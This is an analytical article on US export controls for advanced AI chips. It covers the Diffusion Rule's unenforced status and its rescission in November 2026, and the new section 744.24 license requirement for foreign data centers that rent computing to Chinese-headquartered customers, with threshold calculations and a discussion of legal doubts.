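Trump was in Riyadh that day at the start of a Gulf tour, and Nvidia announced a large sale there to a Saudi state-backed company. By the end of the week, he had also announced a huge data center campus in the United Arab Emirates, under a deal that would reportedly let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed each country about 22,000 B200s over three years, although approved companies had higher limits. The administration had little use for a preset cap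 because it wanted to negotiate sales on this scale itself.

### Who lobbied against the rule, and over which parts

Most of the opposition to the rule was about where American companies could sell chips. Nvidia and the European Commission had objected from the start, and in April 2025 seven Republican senators asked Commerce to withdraw the rule, saying it would push buyers in countries such as Israel toward Chinese suppliers.

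Microsoft's position is the most informative, because it was one of the cloud companies that would have had to apply the conditions. Its president, Brad Smith, objected to the caps but accepted that advanced chips should go into secure, certified data centers. This required little of Microsoft, which could meet such standards more easily than most of its competitors. Still, the changes he requested would have left much of the oversight by cloud providers in place.

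Oracle attacked the cloud provisions more directly. In a blog post about the draft, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, complained that BIS was about to regulate commercial cloud computing around the world, and predicted that Chinese providers such as Alibaba would benefit. Oracle also had a stake in the country limits, because the 7 percent limit for companies with universal status would have applied in Malaysia, where it had announced a $6.5 billion investment three months earlier.

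That limit belongs in both categories. BIS imposed it on cloud companies as a condition of approval, but it restricted where data centers could be located, regardless of what customers did there. A provider that screened every customer perfectly could still have been unable to expand in Malaysia.

John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, also complained that BIS had rushed out a major change days before a new president took office, without meaningful input from industry. His complaint about timing is fair, but BIS gave companies four months to comment before most of the duties applied, and Trump's officials could have used that time to rewrite the caps and keep the rest of the rule.

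#### What the rule's defenders answered

Defenders of the rule disputed that it was mainly a restriction on trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security had paired the new controls with license exceptions and easier approval for data centers, and it intended the caps to push larger operators to accept the security conditions.

These replies support the data center conditions better than they support the caps. BIS could learn from an inspection in Warsaw whether the chips were still there and who was using them. A cap on Poland would have added little beyond limiting how many chips could go missing, and it offended an ally.

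Anthropic and Nvidia argued over how much smuggling there was to prevent. In supporting the rule, Anthropic cited smugglers hiding chips in a fake pregnancy belly and packing them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales." Chinese customs officers had reported cases of both kinds, though neither involved nearly enough hardware for a training cluster. Better evidence came in December 2025, when the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. That supports Anthropic's case for tighter checks on buyers, but is little help in judging whether Switzerland needed a cap.

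The administration kept some of the bargain in another form. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security requirements in line with US requirements. Biden had wanted similar assurances in exchange for a higher cap. The statement was not binding, and it gave cloud providers no duties toward their customers.

### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

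The press release did not repeal the rule. In a January 2026 letter to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, Commerce acknowledged that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a formal rulemaking was complete. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found it still there in mid-2026.

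Suppose an American company shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish cloud provider in August 2025. Before the Diffusion Rule, it would not have needed a license. The rule required one because the order was well above the small-order allowance. BIS had promised not to enforce that requirement, so most companies would have gone ahead. But the government generally has five years to seek a civil fine, so the next administration, which takes office in January 2029, could still seek one for this shipment. The company would have a strong defense if it had relied on BIS's public promise, but some risk would remain.

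In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. In its May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that it was. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit a new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast way to reject it.

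Commerce had argued that the press release was only an early step toward rescinding the rule. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final and so not open to review. But it considered the decision not to enforce the rule final, because Commerce had not asked for comments on it or described any further process that could change it. That decision applied to every company under the rule and suspended all of the rule's licensing and reporting requirements.

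Commerce also argued that it was only using its discretion over which violations to pursue. GAO contrasted this with the Department of Education's 2023 announcement that, for a year, it would not penalize student loan borrowers who missed payments. GAO did not count that as a rule that had to go to Congress, because borrowers still owed the money and interest kept growing. BIS, however, had treated the duties themselves as gone. GAO also cited Commerce's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties," which undercut any claim that it affected nobody outside the agency.

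The legal reasoning is persuasive, but the decision had little practical effect. If Congress had rejected the non-enforcement policy, Trump could have vetoed the resolution. The Congressional Review Act also bars courts from reviewing whether an agency complied with it. Pillsbury, a law firm, concluded that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance, much as they had before. Congress could have used the same act more decisively in early 2025 to repeal the Diffusion Rule and bar BIS from issuing another that was substantially the same, but it did not.

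The replacement was repeatedly delayed. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue "a more streamlined framework." Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, under the new title "AI Action Plan Implementation." GAO wrote in May that it knew of no steps toward a formal rescission. It relied partly on Commerce's January letter, and apparently either did not know about the February submission or did not count it as such a step.

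#### Chinese-owned companies outside China

The pause also cast doubt on an older rule that BIS had never meant to drop. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This stopped a Chinese company from buying the chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example.

In January 2025, BIS used the Diffusion Rule to move this requirement from one part of the regulations to another (Holland & Knight, 2026). Four months later, BIS promised not to enforce the rule, and exporters began to ask whether that promise covered the moved requirement. Morrison Foerster described a wider uncertainty about parts of the rule that only restated earlier BIS policy.

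On May 31, 2026, more than a year after the press release, BIS answered in guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied, including to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treated the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) raised the possibility that Chinese firms had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses during an "18-month enforcement gap," but only about twelve and a half months had passed since the press release. Drawing on a Bloomberg report, the article also said Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

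The officials who denied a gap had the better legal argument. If the Diffusion Rule was still in effect, as GAO found, so was the requirement in its new place. If the press release had somehow restored the earlier regulations, they contained the requirement too. An exporter could avoid it only by reading the promise of non-enforcement to cover the provisions BIS had moved as well as those it had added. That reading was strained, but a company with a large order from a Chinese-owned buyer in Singapore had a strong incentive to try it, and BIS took a year to rule it out.

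The guidance did not settle whether a Chinese-owned company could rent the chips from someone else. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), export controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia that could not buy 5,000 H100s might therefore have rented them from a nearby data center.

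### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, 555 days after the press release, as part of a new rule on data centers that serve Chinese customers. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency stated that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." Together with Morrison Foerster's account, the text gives the following picture:

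| Provision | After November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| License requirement for advanced chips to every country | Removed |
| Control on the weights of advanced closed models (4E091) | Removed |
| Several license exceptions created by the Diffusion Rule | Removed |
| License exception for making advanced chips | Kept |
| American control over foreign-made advanced chips, whatever country they are going to | Kept |
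| License requirements for the countries covered before 2025 | Restored |
| License requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China | Still in force |

The country caps no longer serve a purpose without the worldwide license requirement, nor does red flag 28 without 4E091. As far as 4E091 is concerned, an American provider can again rent a cluster in Virginia to a foreign developer without asking where the finished model will go.

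The exception for making chips, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, was probably the least controversial part of the rule. Chips often cross several borders for packaging and testing, and this exception lets eligible companies move them without a license at each step.

The control over foreign-made chips matters much more for cloud computing. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and many never pass through the United States on their way to data centers in Asia. American export rules can still apply to these chips because the factories use American technology. Before the Diffusion Rule, this control depended partly on a chip's destination, and BIS extended it to all destinations in January 2025. Because BIS kept the extension, it can require a license for a chip shipped from Taiwan to a data center in any other country if it knows of a use there that it wants to control.

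## Licenses for data centers that serve Chinese customers

The controls that replaced the Diffusion Rule address a smaller problem. Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS began by warning companies in May 2025. In November 2026, it introduced a license requirement for foreign data centers that rent out more than about 760 H100s to Chinese customers. Between those dates, BIS relaxed its policy on selling chips to China itself, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to control rentals directly.

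### The warning of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, the day BIS promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, it published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS created no new duty but warned that existing controls might require a license if a company knew that its chips or support would help train a model for a party headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning covered shipping chips to a foreign cloud provider, a provider's new use of chips it already had, and any other support from an American company or engineer.

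BIS named foreign cloud providers because it could legally regulate chip rentals through them. Renting out chips in Malaysia was not an export, but someone had to export the chips there first, and BIS could attach conditions to that export. It could also threaten to put the provider on the Entity List, which would make it hard for the provider to get more American chips.

The statement was weak because the license requirement depended on what a company knew about who would use the model. A data center operator in Malaysia might know that its customer was based in Shanghai, but it could rarely tell whether the finished model would go to an intelligence unit or a weapons laboratory. Training an ordinary commercial chatbot for a Chinese company needed no license under the statement, even on 20,000 chips. The warning probably led careful suppliers to ask more questions, but it did not affect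 most of the rental business.

### Selling chips to China on conditions

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell some chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000. The change covered Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory, but not the B200.

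The text in the Federal Register limits a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia delivered 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. The exporter also has to show that Chinese orders will not use up factory capacity needed for American ones. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave, though Pillsbury noted that the laboratory can test a sample from each batch. No company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau may control the laboratory.

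The conditions require the company that receives the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The license application must describe those procedures and list remote users. A Chinese cloud company that wants H200s therefore has to screen its own customers for the US government, which is roughly what Commerce wanted American providers to do in 2024.

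These conditions apply only to companies that seek a license, and BIS has little ability to check compliance. A Chinese company could submit a list of harmless customers and later rent the chips to somebody else. American officials cannot inspect the records of a data center in Shenzhen at will. The list still has some value, because a false one would give BIS a reason to refuse the company's next order.

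### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Representative Mike Lawler's bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to an item much as it controls the item's export. This would remove the main legal obstacle BIS described in 2009, when it treated renting out computing power as a service outside its regulations.

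The bill would give BIS authority, but providers would have no duties under it until BIS wrote a rule specifying which customers and how much computing it covered. The rule could probably cover chips inside the United States, because American export law already applies to everything in the country. A Chinese developer renting a cluster in Virginia, or its provider, might then need a license.

The House vote sent the bill to the Senate. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress unless the Senate passes it, on its own or as part of the annual defense bill, before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Meanwhile, BIS wrote its November rule under its existing powers.

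### What section 744.24 requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new license requirement in section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since November 19, 2026. A company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology.

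BIS will decide each application case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. That is milder than its treatment of some direct sales. The January policy left B200 shipments to China under a presumption of denial, but a data center in Japan that wants to rent B200s to a Chinese company gets a case-by-case review. BIS's announcement described the rule as aligning remote access with physical shipment, but the rule as written is somewhat more lenient for remote access.

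Under the new restriction, a data center in Japan or Norway can need a license because of who its customers are. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described the restriction as covering data centers in embargoed countries, but BIS already required licenses for those.

#### How much computing counts as significant

The threshold is 12 million TPP. For the H100, that gives:

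12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia sells its newer GB200 systems in racks of 72 chips. The chips in these racks are slightly faster than the standard B200, at about 40,000 TPP each:

72 × 40,000 = 2.88 million TPP per rack

12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 ≈ 4.2 racks

A data center could therefore rent four racks to Chinese customers without a license, but not five.

Twelve million TPP is far below the thresholds in the earlier measures. Dividing TPP by the number of bits gives the speed in trillions of operations per second. At 8 bits, 12 million TPP is 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 1/67 of the 10^20 threshold for clusters in Biden's 2023 order. At 16 bits, it is about 1/133. The Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer in the middle group import more than twice as much TPP each year as a small order.

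A customer with 760 H100s at 40 percent utilization would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, but only about 127 days to do as many as were used to train DeepSeek-V3. Biden's threshold would have missed every foreign model whose training compute had been published at the time. The license threshold is low enough to affect the Chinese developers BIS was worried about.

The threshold is based on how much computing power a customer can use at once, regardless of how long they use it. Renting 800 H100s for a day therefore needs a license, while renting 700 for a year does not, although the second customer gets about 320 times as many chip-hours.

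BIS also tried to stop operators from splitting a rental between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning those whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Most large cloud companies have similar links between their sites, so one with six data centers in Asia may have to count its Chinese customers across all six. The firm suggested that operators consider keeping computing for these customers separate, and that they comment on both the threshold and how the total is calculated.

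#### When a rental needs a license

A supplier has to consider what it knows when it ships the chips. As usual in export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. In practice, a company selling servers to a cloud provider will also have to ask about that provider's customers.

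The license requirement can also arise after the sale. Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 3,000 H100s in December 2026 and tells its supplier that all its customers are Japanese. The supplier has no reason to doubt this and ships the chips without a license. In June 2027, a game studio in Osaka asks to rent 1,000 of them, and the cloud company finds out that the studio's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The rental comes to 15.8 million TPP, so the cloud company must get a license before giving the studio access, even though the chips don't move.

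The result would be the same if the cloud company had bought the chips secondhand from a Korean firm, because BIS applies the requirement to whoever holds them. Building American chips into a foreign-made system does not avoid the requirement either. Export rules normally exempt foreign products with a small enough share of American parts, but BIS removed that exemption here.

If the studio wants only 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, its rental alone is below the threshold. But if the cloud company already rents 100 chips to another Chinese-owned customer, the two rentals total 12.7 million TPP, which is above it. It is unclear whether they should be combined, because BIS refers in one passage to computing for "an entity" headquartered in the listed countries and in another to "companies." A cautious operator would add up its rentals to all Chinese customers.

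The license requirement covers "direct or indirect access," so it also applies when a Chinese customer rents through a middleman. This makes it wider than Commerce's 2024 proposal, which probably would not have covered the customers of a second reseller in the chain. The requirement still depends on what the operator knows. If a reseller in Singapore keeps its customer list secret, the operator has to judge whether the reseller is probably serving a Chinese customer.

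#### Existing services and exceptions

Data centers that already provided this much computing to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions." BIS also gave a 30-day grace period to qualifying shipments already on their way. The public can comment until January 19, four weeks before the license deadline, so operators cannot count on BIS changing the threshold in time.

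The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows its users. BIS considers these less dangerous. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is an obvious beneficiary, but it also develops language models and could use the same chips for both. An operator relying on this exception would have to find out what its customer was running, which a cloud provider usually cannot see.

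### The same rule for every use of the chips

A customer over the threshold counts under section 744.24 whether it uses the chips to train a model, run a chatbot or simulate the weather. The section treats only recommender systems differently. BIS wanted to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models. The table applies the requirement to several rentals, assuming that the operator knows who its customer is and has no other Chinese customers.

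| Rental | Total TPP | License needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s in Japan, to a Beijing developer for a year | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H100s in Japan, to the same developer for a day | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, to the same developer | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two separate sites, to the same developer | 6.3 million per site | No |
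| 5,000 H100s in Japan, to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | 79 million | No, exempt |
| 60,000 H100s in Japan, to a French developer training a very large model | 950 million | No |
| 60,000 H100s in Virginia, to a Beijing developer training a very large model | 950 million | Apparently not |

The last row follows from how export law works. The requirement applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries, and changes of use within a foreign country, so it doesn't apply to a chip that has always been in Virginia. It therefore doesn't cover the largest American data centers, which Trump's 2021 order and the 2024 proposals were about. Representative Gottheimer's draft bill on foreign AI training in American data centers would address that gap.

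This approach is much easier for an operator to follow than the earlier proposals. The operator has to know how many chips each customer can use, which is on the bill, and who the customer's parent company is. Identifying the parent company can be hard, but banks and exporters already have to do it. The operator does not have to estimate utilization, predict whether a rental could result in a large training run, or ask how a customer protects its model weights.

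BIS can also stop a rental by refusing the license based on the operator's answer. Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce would have received a report while the training continued. The Stored Communications Act made that proposal legally doubtful, but it is less of an obstacle to licensing, because many of the operators are foreign and a customer that wants the chips has good reason to agree to be named in a license application.

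BIS will learn almost nothing about AI training in general from these licenses. A data center in Singapore needs one to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese hospital group that analyzes scans, but section 744.24 does not apply to a French or American developer training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The rule makes sense as a way to slow down Chinese AI developers, but it is a poor way for the government to find out who is training the most dangerous models.

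A company can also move its headquarters. A Chinese founder could move the parent company to Singapore, keep most of the engineers in Beijing, and argue that the business is no longer Chinese. BIS's demand for checks on indirect control may catch some of these cases. The number will depend on how much evidence BIS expects from an operator whose customer has a genuine Singapore office.

### Shipments to five more countries

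The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere "higher than normal." Megaspeed, a company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, is based in Singapore.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Oracle, which had complained about the Diffusion Rule and was investing heavily in Malaysia, can therefore receive chips there without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Either company needs a license under section 744.24 if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

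BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule's caps and security standards but kept some pressure on foreign governments. It plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it listed import restrictions and new license requirements among the possible consequences. This threat might persuade Thailand to inspect its data centers, but the United States seems unlikely to restrict imports from Japan over an Osaka operator's mistake about who owned a game studio.

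### Support and criticism

On the day BIS released the rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" and argued that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS had acknowledged the problem with rentals in October 2023, more than three years before it released the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before the release that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

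Much of the early comment on the rule was about who had written it. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. BIS may have disclosed this to give credit, or to avoid blame. Who drafted the rule matters to companies because BIS staff will have to answer their questions and decide their license applications under a text BIS did not write.

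Morrison Foerster expected the rule to have major consequences for many industries, some of which had not anticipated parts of it. Besides data centers, the rule affects factories that make and package advanced chips, which now have fewer ways to show that a chip design from a customer in a restricted country is harmless. This change is meant to stop Chinese companies from designing their own AI chips and having them made abroad.

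### Legal doubts

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concluded that the rule materially narrows BIS's 2009 opinion on renting out computing power without entirely overturning it. BIS could narrow the opinion because the Export Control Reform Act lets it control "in-country transfers," which the act defines as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. On this view, an operator that begins to serve large Chinese customers has changed the end use of its chips.

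That reading is reasonable for a data center that used to do its own research and now rents out its machines, but more doubtful for an ordinary cloud company. The Japanese operator in the example could argue that it still holds the chips and uses them to run a rental business, and that only its customers have changed. It could add that the House would not have needed to pass the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this power, although courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law.

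An operator may struggle to put these arguments to a judge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on court review of agencies. A court might hear the arguments only when BIS tries to fine someone. Few foreign operators will want to risk a fine while they need BIS's approval to get more chips.

BIS's position is weaker still for rentals that began before the rule. Morrison Foerster called BIS's statements about whether those earlier deployments were legal "significant but contestable." If BIS means that some of them were already illegal, it has to explain why its published opinions of 2009 and 2014 suggested otherwise. It would have a good case against an operator that knew its customer was working for Chinese military intelligence, since the May 2025 statement had warned about that, but a very weak case against an operator that rented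 chips to a commercial chatbot company in 2025.

BIS had also not objected in May 2026, when it confirmed that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the confirmation did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had. An operator could reasonably have concluded that its existing business was safe.

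The same doubt may explain the odd penalty for existing services. A data center that keeps serving the same Chinese customer on the same chips is not exporting anything or changing how the chips are used, so BIS may lack a clear violation to punish. But BIS can deny the operator new chips, which is probably a worse threat to a cloud company than a fine.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the rule as one of two sudden problems for Chinese developers. The other was that American AI companies had begun to block distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A week after the rule took effect, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that both problems were delaying GLM-5.5, the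 next major model from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

The rule seems unlikely to have caused much of that delay so quickly. Existing rentals can continue without a license until mid-February, and most of the training for a model due in November would have been finished by then. Some data center operators may have turned away new Chinese business as soon as they read the rule. The blocks on distillation could take effect immediately, so they probably explain more of the delay so far.

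Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects a bigger effect later. It usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This is its worst case, because BIS may grant some licenses and a data center can still rent up to 12 million TPP to Moonshot without one.

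Under that allowance, Moonshot could use 760 H100s at 40 percent utilization to repeat the final training run of Kimi K2, its 2025 model, in just under four months. It could also run its experiments on chips at other, unlinked data centers. Training a model that needed ten times as much computing would take more than three years on the same 760 chips.
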